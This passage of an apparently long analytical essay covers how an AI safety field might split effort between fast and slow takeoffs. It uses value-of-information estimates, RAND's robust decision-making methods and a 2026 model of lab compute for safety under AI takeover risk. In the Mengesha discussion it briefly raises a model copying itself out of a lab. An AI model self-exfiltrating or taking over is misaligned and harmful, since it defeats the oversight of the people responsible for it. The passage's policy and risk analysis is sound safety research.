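Howard notes that knowing whether an event will happen is worth at least as much as knowing its correct probability. In this example it is worth far more, because a field that knew whether the takeoff would be fast could put all its effort on the right side. It should be willing to give up 49 units to find out. Forecasters can only offer a better estimate of p, and even a perfect answer to the dispute between 20% and 50% is worth only about a tenth as much.

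In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated the value of a similar correction in the spending model. Cook compared a short forecast for AGI, with a median of 2027, and a medium one from Metaculus, with a median of 2039. The value of changing one's mind is the increase in the discounted chance of success from switching to the best schedule for the new belief, assuming the new belief is right. For someone who goes from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one, switching raises that chance by about 40%. For the opposite change of mind, switching raises it by about 20%, which would turn a 25% chance into 30%.

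Those headline figures cover two models. The main spending model gives gains of 35% and 20%. The second, in which people build up skills and other capacity as well as money, gives 45% and 18%. Small changes in credence are worth much less in both models. Cook found little or no gain when someone's credence in the short forecast changed by less than 10%, and very little when it moved between 40% and 60%.

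It is less clear who should pay most for better timelines. In the summary, Cook reports a larger gain for people who wrongly expect AGI to be late, but in the analysis the gain is larger for people wrongly confident that it is near, especially if alignment is hard. The answer may depend on how hard alignment is, though Cook doesn't say so. Gains are smallest if alignment is easy, probably because most schedules then work well. Cook was also less sure of these results than of the spending recommendations, and expected the gains to be smaller once the other inputs were also treated as uncertain.

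A forecast has no value to someone who would do the same thing whatever it predicted. Cook thought funders were spending so little that a push for more was justified under either forecast. Small donors can be in the same position. For example, if 30 units already go to fast-takeoff work and 70 to slow-takeoff work, a small donor should fund fast-takeoff work when p is above 12.5% and slow-takeoff work when it is below. Settling whether p is 20% or 50% is worth about 5 units to a field that can rearrange all its work, but nothing to this donor, who would fund fast-takeoff work in both cases. If the dispute is between 5% and 20%, the donor's best choice depends on the answer, and knowing it makes the gift about a third more valuable.

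How much the field should spend on a better estimate also depends on the input. If p ranges from 10% to 50% and L from 1/3 to 10, learning p exactly is worth about 5 units, and learning L exactly is worth about 11 if the doubt about leverage concerns the fast scenario. Leverage is harder to study, and nobody will learn it exactly, but a study that removed half of the possible loss from not knowing it would still be worth slightly more than perfect knowledge of p.

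Measuring how AI research works may be a better use of resources for estimating p than collecting more opinions. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never occurs when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range, and occurs 85% of the time when it is in the fastest fifth. If explosions and fast takeoffs always occurred together, learning that progress is in the slowest fifth would move the fast side's share from 74 units to zero, and learning that it is in the fastest fifth would move it to 94. The real link is looser, since an explosion as Tadepalli defines it could take years. Still, published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and better data from the leading labs could narrow that range.

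Some improvements would cost very little. The Future of Humanity Institute researchers discussed the probability of early AI before giving Cotton-Barratt their estimates, but they did not discuss the relevance of present work or the resources that others would supply. Cotton-Barratt thought that sharing the main considerations might be enough to bring such estimates closer together. A few days spent discussing leverage would use a tiny part of most safety budgets, and leverage accounts for most of the uncertainty under the invented field's ranges.

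## Robust decision-making and other methods for deep uncertainty

Someone who finds 20% and 50% equally credible as estimates of p can plan for their average, 35%. But members of the invented field may disagree about how credible each estimate is. If one member gives 50% nine times the weight of 20% and another does the reverse, their averages are 47% and 23%, and their best splits are 73 and 47 units. Perhaps neither has evidence that would persuade the other.

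*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines uncertainty as deep when the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, the likelihood of future events or the best model of how actions lead to consequences. Some definitions add disagreement about how good or bad the outcomes would be. One quoted in *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) also covers situations where people know only that they don't know. The dispute over p is milder than that, since the field can at least list the values that informed people defend.

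Methods for deep uncertainty work without a single agreed set of probabilities, but they still need a list of possible cases, a model of how each plan would do in each case, and a measure of success.

### Testing a plan until it fails

Robust decision-making (RDM) is the best-known of these methods. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed it around the turn of the millennium. Analysts usually predict the future and then recommend the best response. Lempert and colleagues think this leads to gridlock when people argue over the prediction, or to overconfidence when they trust a plan that works only if the prediction is right. In RDM, analysts instead start with a plan, run a model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for what the cases where the plan fails have in common.

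Lempert and colleagues' main example is a water agency in Southern California. Its 2005 plan ignored climate change, so in 2007 RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures. Costs were at least 20% above the original best estimate in about 120 of them. Three of the six uncertain inputs explained most of these failures, but only in combination: less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. The managers could then look for ways to address that combination instead of arguing about the climate in general.

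The same method can test the invented field's plan. The options are the possible splits, starting with 43 units for the fast takeoff, the amount that suits p = 20% and L = 3. Suppose the uncertainties are p, anywhere from 10% to 50%, and L, anywhere from 1 to 9. The two-scenario formula with logarithmic returns relates the options to the uncertainties. The measure of performance is regret, converted into an equivalent share of the budget wasted, and the plan fails if that share is above 10%.

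Next, researchers in the field test the plan against many possible futures. Fifteen are enough here because the model is simple. The table shows the equivalent waste from allocating 43 units to the fast takeoff.

| Leverage ratio | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 30% | p = 40% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 23% | 11% | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| L = 3 | 7% | 0% | 3% | 11% | 19% |
| L = 9 | 1% | 13% | 24% | 33% | 39% |

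The plan fails in eight futures. Analysts with thousands of runs use statistical algorithms to describe such failures, a step called scenario discovery, but here the pattern can be seen by eye. Six of the failures occur when L multiplied by the odds of a fast takeoff is above about 1.9, and the other two occur when that product is below about 0.27. The plan can therefore tolerate a high p if L is 1, or a high L if p is 10%.

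The field can then revise the plan. Giving the fast takeoff 60 units instead of 43 cuts the failures from eight to six. It repairs four futures in which the fast takeoff deserved more and spoils two in which it deserved less. (These counts aren't probabilities of failure, because nobody has said that the 15 futures are equally likely.)

Finally, the field compares the trade-offs. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what someone would have to believe to choose one option over another. The 60-unit plan does better than the 43-unit plan when L times the odds is above 1.06. If everyone accepts that L is 3, this means a p above 26%. A disagreement over whether p is 30% or 50% therefore doesn't affect this choice, but a disagreement over whether it is 20% or 30% does.

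This kind of question helped to reverse an official finding in 2007, when the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 inputs and found that the likelihood of a large attack and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover mattered most. The guarantee saved taxpayers money under almost any assumption about that share except zero, and Congress renewed it. The agencies had fixed a disputed input at a single, unlikely value, and it is easy to make the same mistake in an allocation model.

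### Rules for choosing without probabilities

RDM leaves the final choice to the people involved, who may still want a rule for making it. Several such rules exist, and they can lead to very different splits of effort from the same facts.

To compare them, suppose an even split gives a 30% chance of success in a fast takeoff and a 60% chance in a slow one. Each doubling of effort adds 6 percentage points on the fast side and 2 on the slow side, so L is 3 as before. The table shows the overall chance of success. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible split for each p.

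| Units for the fast takeoff | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 50% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57.5% | 50.0% | 42.6% | 3.2 points |
| 43 | 57.2% | 50.9% | 44.5% | 1.2 points |
| 53 | 56.9% | 51.0% | 45.2% | 0.6 points |
| 56 | 56.8% | 51.0% | 45.3% | 0.7 points |
| 75 | 55.6% | 50.7% | 45.8% | 1.9 points |

Maximin chooses the option with the best worst case. Because a fast takeoff is more dangerous, the worst case for every split in the table is p = 50%, so maximin gives the fast side 75 units. It would do the same even if only one outlier put p at 50% and everyone else put it at 10%. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, finds maximin often too conservative for similar reasons.

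Minimax regret is less extreme because it compares each split with what was achievable. At p = 50% the chance of success is low whatever the field does, and the rule doesn't penalise a split for that. It gives the fast side about 53 units, where regret is roughly 0.6 points whether p turns out to be 10% or 50%. The same review describes Iverson's 2012 application of the rule to the equivalent problem in climate economics. Iverson used a standard climate model and allowed several values for the climate's sensitivity to emissions, the damage from warming, and the weight on growth relative to the environment.

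Satisficing means accepting any option that is good enough. If the field wants at least a 45% chance of success, the splits of 53, 56 and 75 units all pass at every p in the range, so it needs another reason to choose among them. If it wants at least 50%, every possible split fails once p is above about 34%. At p = 50%, the fast side would need about 160 units to raise overall success to 50%, which is more than the whole budget. The field would have to look for a different kind of action, such as making a fast takeoff less likely. Prompting that search is one of the main purposes of RDM.

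Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts with a best guess and a goal. The analyst works out how wrong the guess could be before each plan misses the goal, and prefers the plan that tolerates the largest error. Suppose the best guess is p = 20% and the goal is a 50% chance of success. Giving the fast side 60 units meets the goal until p reaches 33.7%, the highest limit of any split. The 43-unit plan, the best if the guess is right, meets it until p reaches 32.8%.

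The split that info-gap analysis recommends depends heavily on the goal. With a goal of 53%, it gives the fast side 48 units, and with a goal of 45% it gives 77. A lower goal can still be met at a higher p, but only by a plan that prepares for a fast takeoff. So people who disagree about p may be able to agree on a split with this method, but only if they first agree on how much success is enough.

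### Minimax regret and the range of cases

Minimax regret gives 53 units to the fast takeoff when p is between 10% and 50%, while maximising expected value at p = 30% gives it 56. The difference hardly matters, because if 56 is right, choosing 53 is equivalent to wasting about 0.2% of the budget.

The two results are probably close because both calculations start from the same range. The minimax split is exactly the split that maximises expected value when p is 27.6%, and that figure is close to 30% because both lie near the middle of 10–50%. Applying the minimax rule therefore amounts in effect to choosing a probability, which depends largely on the choice of range, so the closeness doesn't show that the field can do without probabilities at no loss.

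Minimax regret offers a fair compromise. With 53 units on the fast side, a member who is sure p is 10% thinks the field is wasting the equivalent of 15% of its budget, and a member who is sure p is 50% thinks it is wasting 10%. With 56 units, the figures are 18% and 7%. If the field measured regret as a share of the budget instead of in points of success, the compromise would be an even split, and both members would put the waste at 12%.

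Changing the range has a bigger effect than changing the rule.

| Range of p | Minimax regret | Expected value at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 61 units | 62 units |
| 10% to 50% | 53 units | 56 units |
| 5% to 50% | 48 units | 53 units |
| 1% to 50% | 42 units | 51 units |
| 10% to 70% | 63 units | 67 units |
| 10% to 90% | 72 units | 75 units |
| 0% to 100% | 68 units | 75 units |

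If one member persuades the others to count p = 1% as a possibility, the minimax split falls from 53 units to 42, even if they all think that value very unlikely. If they maximised expected value instead, giving p = 1% a 5% weight and keeping 95% on p = 30% would lower the split only from 56 units to 55. Minimax regret doesn't let people discount a view they find implausible, as expected value does, so they must either include it fully or leave it out.

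Members therefore argue about which values of p belong in the range instead of how likely a fast takeoff is. This may be easier, since people who can't agree on a number can sometimes agree that 1% and 90% are too extreme. It may also be harder, because members now have a reason to insist on extreme values. For example, someone who wants more work on the fast takeoff gains 10 units by raising the top of the range from 50% to 70%.

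Readers of *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an introduction to these methods for the effective altruism community, debated this problem. One called minimising regret "fanatically worst case-focused" and pointed out that excluding the least likely cases would be arbitrary too. The reply was that this objection was fair, but that there are better ways to select cases than choosing them arbitrarily. Climate researchers, for instance, use a shared set of scenarios that many experts helped to write. AI safety researchers could do something similar for takeoff, though they may disagree more about which scenarios to include.

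### Plans that change at agreed signals

In the water agency's case, letting the plan change prevented most of the failures. The agency would check every five years whether the gap between projected demand and supply had passed a set threshold, and act if it had. With the same short-term investments, this cut the number of high-cost futures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with some extra early work on recycling and water storage, which cut the number to 25.

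An adaptive plan consists of initial actions, signals to watch for, and responses agreed on in advance. The invented field could spend 50 units now, half on each side, and hold back the other 50 until it had better evidence about p and L. It could then bring the fast side's total to anything from 25 to 75 units. If the evidence settled both inputs, this plan would pass the earlier test in all 15 futures, whereas the fixed 43-unit plan failed in eight. If the field instead split 75 units evenly now and held back only 25, the plan would fail in three.

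All of this assumes that the evidence comes in time. The water agency could review its plan every five years because droughts and population growth develop slowly. A takeoff that lasts six months could begin and end between two annual reviews. Mengesha (2026) argues more generally in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that severe harms and short response times could make it undesirable or infeasible for institutions to learn by doing over decades, as nuclear safety and public health bodies did.

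A reserve can therefore be worse than no reserve. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, and a signal might reveal which before the takeoff starts. If no signal comes, the reserve is useless in a fast takeoff, but in a slow one the field has time to spend the whole reserve on it. The table compares three ways to spend the first 50 units against a fixed plan that gives 56 of the 100 units to the fast side.

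| First 50 units, fast / slow | Gain if the signal comes, as extra budget | Loss if it doesn't, as wasted budget | Chance of a signal needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 | 13% | 20% | 64% |
| 40 / 10 | 11% | 5% | 34% |
| 50 / 0 | 8% | 1% | 10% |

If the field splits the first 50 units evenly, the reserve is worthwhile only if the signal is more likely than not to come in time. If it spends most of those units on the fast takeoff instead, it keeps most of the benefit and loses much less when the signal fails, because only a slow takeoff leaves time to prepare later. The last row makes waiting look better than it is, because some slow-takeoff work has to start early.

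Reserves also differ in how quickly people can use them. A funder can move money in a day, but a researcher who has spent five years on institutions for a slow takeoff can't become an expert on emergency containment in a month. Cook and Corlouer assumed that last-minute spending would achieve far less than ordinary spending. Reserves probably work best when the field has decided in advance what to buy and from whom.

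Choosing the signal is also difficult. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed signals let harm build up undetected. For takeoff speed, a possible signal is how much AI has accelerated AI research. Lifland and colleagues' inference of a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 would have met the trigger in many plausible plans. But AI research could accelerate in 2026 and still take years to produce AI far beyond human experts, so a field that committed its entire reserve at that point would be treating evidence about timelines as evidence about takeoff speed.

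An agreed signal also helps when many funders have to act together. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When the players didn't know exactly where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it and understood the stakes. Funders who all wait for "clear evidence" of a fast takeoff, without saying what would count, could fail in the same way.

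### What people have proposed for AI

Mengesha proposes a public register of if-then plans. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger the action, and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. Their current safety policies contain triggers, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but Mengesha finds that these mostly concern events inside one company and one type of hazard. They wouldn't cover, for example, a model that copies itself out of a lab but can't improve itself.

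The register covers responses to a crisis, not the division of research effort, and Mengesha doesn't simulate how well it would work. But funders could file the same kind of plan, for example by promising to move a third of their grants if a named measure of AI progress passed a stated level.

Other proposals are closer to RDM as RAND practises it. *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* lists AI governance among the areas where the method would be most useful. Advocates have sketched a simulation whose uncertain inputs could include the pace of capability gains and the number of secret AI projects, and whose policy options could include audits, licences and controls on computing hardware. Another idea is a consultancy that would test the plans of AI policy groups in tens of thousands of simulated futures. None of these proposals has produced results yet.

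RAND's own recent arguments are more general. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends these methods for societies going through rapid transformation, arguing that predictions can undermine trust when experts are sure to be surprised. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) describes the aim of RDM as improving decisions rather than predictions. Neither applies these methods to AI safety effort.

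RDM has been used in water management and insurance, but for AI it is still mostly a proposal. Gan's 2026 model is an exception because it produces numbers, calculating minimax regret for a lab's computing power, but it covers only that rule and not the whole RDM process.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that AI needs both scenarios and estimates, as in nuclear power and aviation, because scenarios alone "cannot support real decision-making trade-offs". In the invented field, for example, stress tests can show that a late signal would ruin the plan, but deciding how much to hold in reserve still requires judging whether the chance of a timely signal is nearer 10% or 64%.

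### Whether robustness depends on hidden probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing, the rule that RDM's developers most often recommend. It favours the option that performs acceptably across the widest range of plausible futures or probabilities. They find the rule appealing but think its defenders need to explain it further.

The philosopher John Broome takes the opposing view. He accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't fix precise probabilities, but advises making the best estimates possible and maximising expected value anyway. The standard reply is that a plan that is best under one person's guess may be terrible under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. Mogensen and Thorstad note that this reply also counts against maximin and similar rules, because these rules let one or two extreme probabilities determine the choice and ignore the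 moderate ones.

Robust satisficing judges a plan by how many of the plausible probabilities it can cope with, which seems to avoid both faults. But there are infinitely many values between 1% and 50%, so the range has to be measured somehow, and the choice of measure can change which plan wins. Suppose a plan is acceptable when its regret is equivalent to wasting at most 10% of the budget, and L is 3. Giving the fast side 25 units is then acceptable for p from 2.6% to 22%, and giving it 53 units for p from 13% to 50%. The 53-unit plan wins by 37 points to 20 if every percentage point counts equally, but the 25-unit plan wins if every doubling of the odds does, because it copes with an 11-fold range of odds rather than a 7-fold one.

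Giving every percentage point equal weight looks very much like believing that all values of p in the range are equally likely. Anyone who believes this can average the values and maximise expected value. For the 10–50% range, this means using p = 30% and giving the fast side 56 units. Robust satisficing would then rely on probabilities, which it is meant to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad trace the problem to the rule's predecessors, one of which explicitly used a uniform distribution over probabilities.

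Defenders of robust decision-making can reply that when evidence is vague, the right state of belief may also be vague, and a whole set of probabilities describes it better than any single member could. On this view, there is no fact about which member of the set is correct, so a measure of how much of the set supports a plan is not a probability.

Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this reply is. Writers on RDM often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which implies that a correct one exists. The reply also fails when analysts count futures instead of probabilities, as they usually do, because exactly one future will happen. In that case, Mogensen and Thorstad find it harder to rebut the charge that RDM implicitly relies on probabilities.

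Readers of *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* had the same disagreement in a more practical context. One asked why total ignorance was a problem, since a person with n possibilities and no further information can give each a probability of 1/n. Another mentioned that analysts usually do sample their inputs evenly, to explore the whole range. They can do this to examine every case without believing that the cases are equally likely.

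The 1/n rule also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If they count only "fast" and "slow" takeoffs, p is 50% and the fast side gets 75 units. If they divide takeoffs into under one year, one to three years and over three years, and call only the first group fast, p is 33% and the fast side gets 60 units.

A critic of the 1/n rule added that real evidence is rarely balanced. People usually have reasons on both sides and no principled way to weigh them, so any precise figure feels made up. Someone who starts at 50% and then learns a small fact in favour of a fast takeoff should move slightly above 50%, yet 50% may still seem just as reasonable. The defender replied that this might confuse what the best current estimate is with how much it would improve with further research. Even if research couldn't change the estimate, the field would still need some estimate to act on.

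The two sides may disagree less in practice. *How to think about an uncertain future* argues that people who plan for the distant future rely too much on expected value calculations, because these suggest false precision and distract people from the possibility that the world will change. It doesn't deny that maximising true expected value could be the right aim, so someone who accepts Broome's theory could accept this criticism too, and use stress tests to find which estimates deserve more care.

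Even if robustness is worth having, it isn't obvious why the standard should be "good enough" rather than "best". Mogensen and Thorstad answer with an argument from voting theory, treating each plausible probability as a voter. If each one votes only for the plan that is best at that probability, similar plans can split the vote. Suppose the invented field is choosing between 40 and 70 units for the fast takeoff, with L at 3 and p between 10% and 50%. The 70-unit plan is better for 21 of the 40 percentage points in that range, so it wins. If a 75-unit plan is added, it takes 3 points from the 70-unit plan, and the 40-unit plan wins by 19 points to 18, even though it is no better than before.

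The problem disappears if, at each probability, every plan with at least a 50% chance of success counts as acceptable. With the success rates used earlier, the 70-unit plan is acceptable for p up to 33.3%, the 75-unit plan up to 32.7% and the 40-unit plan up to 32.4%. The 70-unit plan ranks first whether or not the 75-unit plan is included.

This works only if the standard is fixed. Many RDM studies define "good enough" as low regret, which depends on the best available option, so adding a new plan can make a previously acceptable plan unacceptable. RAND's researchers defend regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish later compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard is better, especially for global catastrophes. If nobody could have prevented human extinction, regret would be zero, but the extinction would still be an unacceptable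 catastrophe.

Under a fixed standard, an improvement counts only if it crosses the threshold, which is a drawback for AI safety. If the goal is a 50% chance of success, neither raising that chance from 40% to 49% nor raising it from 51% to 60% counts, although each would reduce the chance of catastrophe by nine percentage points. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that other voting methods need no such threshold and might be better than approval voting.

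Experience can't yet show whether robust decision-making (RDM) works better than other methods. RAND's researchers have said that its benefits need empirical testing, and studies have looked at how people use and perceive its tools. But Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has been able to observe the long-run results of policies chosen this way. Evidence that ordinary forecasting fails under deep uncertainty doesn't help much either, because it supports every alternative to forecasting equally.

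## A 2026 model of compute for safety, tested input by input

Gan models a lab's computing power, or compute, when a takeoff is already under way. A regulator wants more compute for safety research, and it has to come from either customers or capability research. The model doesn't recommend a split of effort between fast and slow takeoffs, but it is a good test of which disputes matter because Gan recalculated the model's answer under dozens of alternative inputs.

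### The example behind the numbers

Several of the main inputs come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The group suggested four ways to slow development within the United States:

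- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research
- a ban on using models less than about nine months old for AI research
- a cap on each company's existential risk, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors

Gan starts from an 18-month full-speed takeoff with a 75% risk of AI takeover, based on numbers the group made up to illustrate the cap. In that example, the cap reduces the risk to about 40%. Elsewhere the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped.

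Gan built the model to reproduce these judgments, so its results follow from the example and don't measure how dangerous AI is. The model also needs a figure for how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan estimated it by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. But in the example, 40% was the risk with risk caps, not with a pause. If Gan had used 50% instead, the fitted productivity would have been about 30% lower.

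### Capability, knowledge and hazard

Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can do all of a lab's coding, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed the lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Capability rises at the rate

φ(F) × √(xK)

where x is the share of compute in capability research, K is total compute, and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of that capability. φ rises tenfold over the takeoff because better models do better research. Halving x cuts the rate by 29% at any given date and capability, but it delays the end of the takeoff by only 4.1 months, because the lab has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

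Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05))

where s is the share of compute in safety research. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since the lab also learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling safety's share from 5% to 20% speeds up learning by only half.

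The hazard, or monthly rate of catastrophe, is

(h(F) + k(F) × rate of progress) × e^(−S)

In the model, h is the hazard from running a model of a given capability for a month, and k is the hazard from each step to a more capable one. Slowing down leaves the lab running dangerous models for longer, but it gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the next step. Every 0.69 units of knowledge halve the hazard. At full speed, the hazard adds up to 1.39 over the takeoff, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−1.39)). Three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

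### Who gives up the compute

The regulator wants the lowest possible risk but caps customers' losses at what Gan calls the service budget. In the main case, this budget is 11.5% of the services customers would otherwise receive during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. The regulator also requires every capability milestone to arrive within 12 months of its full-speed date.

If customers give up all the extra compute, at a constant rate, their share falls from 45% to 35.2% and safety's rises from 5% to 14.8%. Nearly tripling safety's share speeds up learning by only 36%, but that cuts the risk from 75% to 57.7%.

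Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research reduces the hazard 25% more than a point taken from customers, because it also delays the end of the takeoff by about 0.11 months and so gives knowledge more time to accumulate. But the delay also makes customers wait longer for better models, and for the compute that capability research will release when the takeoff ends.

The better source therefore depends on how much of that released compute customers can use. In Gan's full redeployment case, customers get 95% of all compute once the takeoff is over, so they lose a lot from delay. With no redeployment they stay at 45%, perhaps because a data centre built for training is badly suited to serving customers. The break-even point, which Gan calls the funding threshold, is 63.5%. If customers could use more than that after the takeoff, they should give up the extra compute now,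 but if they could use less, capability research should give up some too.

### Which inputs change the answer

The table shows how the threshold changes when Gan varies one input at a time. If the threshold rises above 95%, capability research should contribute even with full redeployment.

| Input | Values | Funding threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff | 9, 18, 36 months | 60.6%, 63.5%, 60.9% |
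| Risk at full speed | 25%, 75% | 63.5%, 63.5% |
| Share of compute in capability research | 35%, 50%, 65% | 46.6%, 63.5%, 97.4% |
| Response of research speed to compute (exponent) | 0.3, 0.5, 1 | 98.2%, 63.5%, 41.1% |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | 50%, 75%, 90% | 63.5%, 75.2%, 116% |
| Value of customer services (exponent) | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 240%, 63.5%, 42.9% |
| Service budget | 11.5%, 34.5% | 63.5%, 106.5% |

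Takeoff length and the risk of catastrophe, the two inputs people argue about most, hardly affect whether research or customers are the better source of compute for safety. In a longer takeoff, each percentage point of compute taken from research causes more delay, but customers whose compute goes to safety also go without it for longer, and the two effects nearly cancel. The level of risk doesn't affect the ranking at all, because multiplying the hazard by a constant changes the value of compute from both sources in the same proportion.

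Gan refitted the model for each takeoff length so that the full-speed risk was always 75%. The model therefore assumes that a shorter takeoff is no more dangerous, though many people expect it to be. Dropping this assumption probably wouldn't change who should give up compute, because the level of risk doesn't affect the threshold. The answer could change if a short takeoff also made safety research much less productive, but productivity would have to fall to about 14% of the fitted value before customers should give up compute even without redeployment.

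Some less debated inputs do reverse the answer. Capability research should contribute in both redeployment cases if its share of compute is above 64%, and in neither if that share is below 42%. It should also contribute in both if the exponent on research compute is below 0.31, and in neither if the exponent is above 0.85. When the exponent is low, cutting research compute hardly slows progress, so customers lose little.

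The research share may be above or below 64%. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. According to Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. From that figure, Gan concludes that the compute for safety should come from capability research. But the remaining 73% or more also covers free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research alone could still be below 64%. The companies could measure this share now, unlike the probability of a fast takeoff.

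How to value customer services is harder to settle. Gan assumes that their value rises with the square root of their quantity, so doubling them makes them worth 1.4 times as much. If their value levels off faster, taking compute from customers who already have little does more harm, and the compute should come from research instead. Short-run data on how customers respond to prices suggest that the value does level off much faster, though demand may respond more strongly over longer periods. A larger service budget also favours taking compute from research, because customers have less compute left to give up.

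### What the wrong choice costs

At the main budget, taking safety compute from the wrong source usually raises risk less than using it at the wrong time. Without redeployment, the best constant division cuts capability research to 40.7% of compute and leaves a 54.8% risk. If all the safety compute comes from customers' share instead, the risk is 57.7%, about 3 points higher. Keeping customers as the only source but doing most of the safety research early lowers the risk to 51%. A simpler plan, which puts 25.8% of compute into safety for roughly the first 12 months and 5% after that, does nearly as well, with a 52.1% risk.

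Early safety research helps because it protects against everything that follows, and because customers lose less while the lab's models are still weak and its compute is small. Once the safety research is well timed, cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by at most another 0.9 points.

The source matters more if research starts with a larger share of compute. At a 65% share, still without redeployment, cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by 8.5 points more than well-timed customer funding alone. So if Anthropic's accounts do put research's share above the 64% line, choosing the wrong source could raise the risk considerably.

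AI Futures Project prefers to do most of the slowing late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and the AI systems available to help with safety are smartest. Gan's main model holds the productivity of safety research constant, so it leaves out the benefit of smarter AI help. In Gan's analysis, safety's share of compute should keep falling relative to the customers' share unless safety research becomes at least 3.2 times as productive over the takeoff. People who expect AI to do most alignment research might well predict a bigger rise than that.

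### The level of risk

Takeoff length hardly affects where the compute for safety should come from, but it strongly affects how much risk remains. With the same percentage service budget and well-timed safety research using compute taken from customers, the risk falls from 75% at full speed to 51% in an 18-month takeoff and 25% in a 36-month one.

The longer takeoff gives the extra safety research twice as long to accumulate. Even at a constant 14.8% share, the extra knowledge cuts the final hazard by about 43% after 18 months and 66% after 36. If the full-speed risk were 25% instead of 75%, the same kind of plan would leave a risk of about 14% in an 18-month takeoff.

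These results can give a rough value for leverage (L) in the invented field, but the value depends on what counts as a unit of effort. Suppose the 18-month takeoff represents the fast scenario and the 36-month takeoff the slow one. Giving up the same percentage of services lowers the risk by 24 points in the fast scenario and 50 in the slow one, so L is about 0.5. At p = 20%, the fast takeoff would get 11 of the 100 units.

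But compute grows 64-fold in 36 months and only eightfold in 18, so the same percentage is 3.7 times as much in the longer takeoff. Per unit of services lost, the shorter takeoff gains more. L is then about 1.8, and the fast takeoff would get 31 units. (These are average gains, and they ignore work by other people.)

The length of the takeoff may depend on policy, but this single-lab model can't show that. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition between three labs. In its model, the labs finish in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common limit on research set to maximise their joint payoff. That limit cuts the risk from 75% to 4.1%. Requiring every lab to use 25% of its compute for safety cuts it only to 53.6%, because the labs keep racing.

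### Committing before the technology is known

Gan also considers a regulator who must choose one constant split of compute before learning how safety research works, with 13 possible scenarios. In some, safety research is less productive than expected, or half of what the lab learns early no longer protects against the strongest models. In others, the danger continues after the takeoff, or safety work also advances capability.

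The regulator uses minimax regret to choose among 11,804 divisions of compute, which vary in steps of half a percentage point. A division's regret is how much higher its risk is than that of the best division within the budget for the true technology. With full redeployment and the main budget, the regulator allocates 50% of compute to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers.

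| Safety technology | Risk at full speed | Risk under the fixed division | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Half the productivity | 93.5% | 88.4% | 0 |
| A quarter of the productivity | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| Danger continues after the takeoff | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0 |
| Safety work also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 points |
| The same, and safety learning grows with total compute | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 points |

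In the ten technologies where safety work doesn't advance capability, regret never exceeds 0.28 points under any budget or redeployment case. Neither the cost to customers nor the pace of development in these technologies depends on how well safety research works, so the regulator knows in advance which divisions fit the budget. In the main case, the best choice is the largest safety share the budget allows, whether that research is productive or weak.

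However, a division with low regret can still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the chosen division has zero regret, because no other constant division within the budget does better, but it still leaves a 97% chance of catastrophe. Mogensen and Thorstad's objection to regret applies here. Measuring regret in percentage points also makes the worst cases look less important, because when every option leaves a risk of 97% or more, their risks can differ by at most 3 points.

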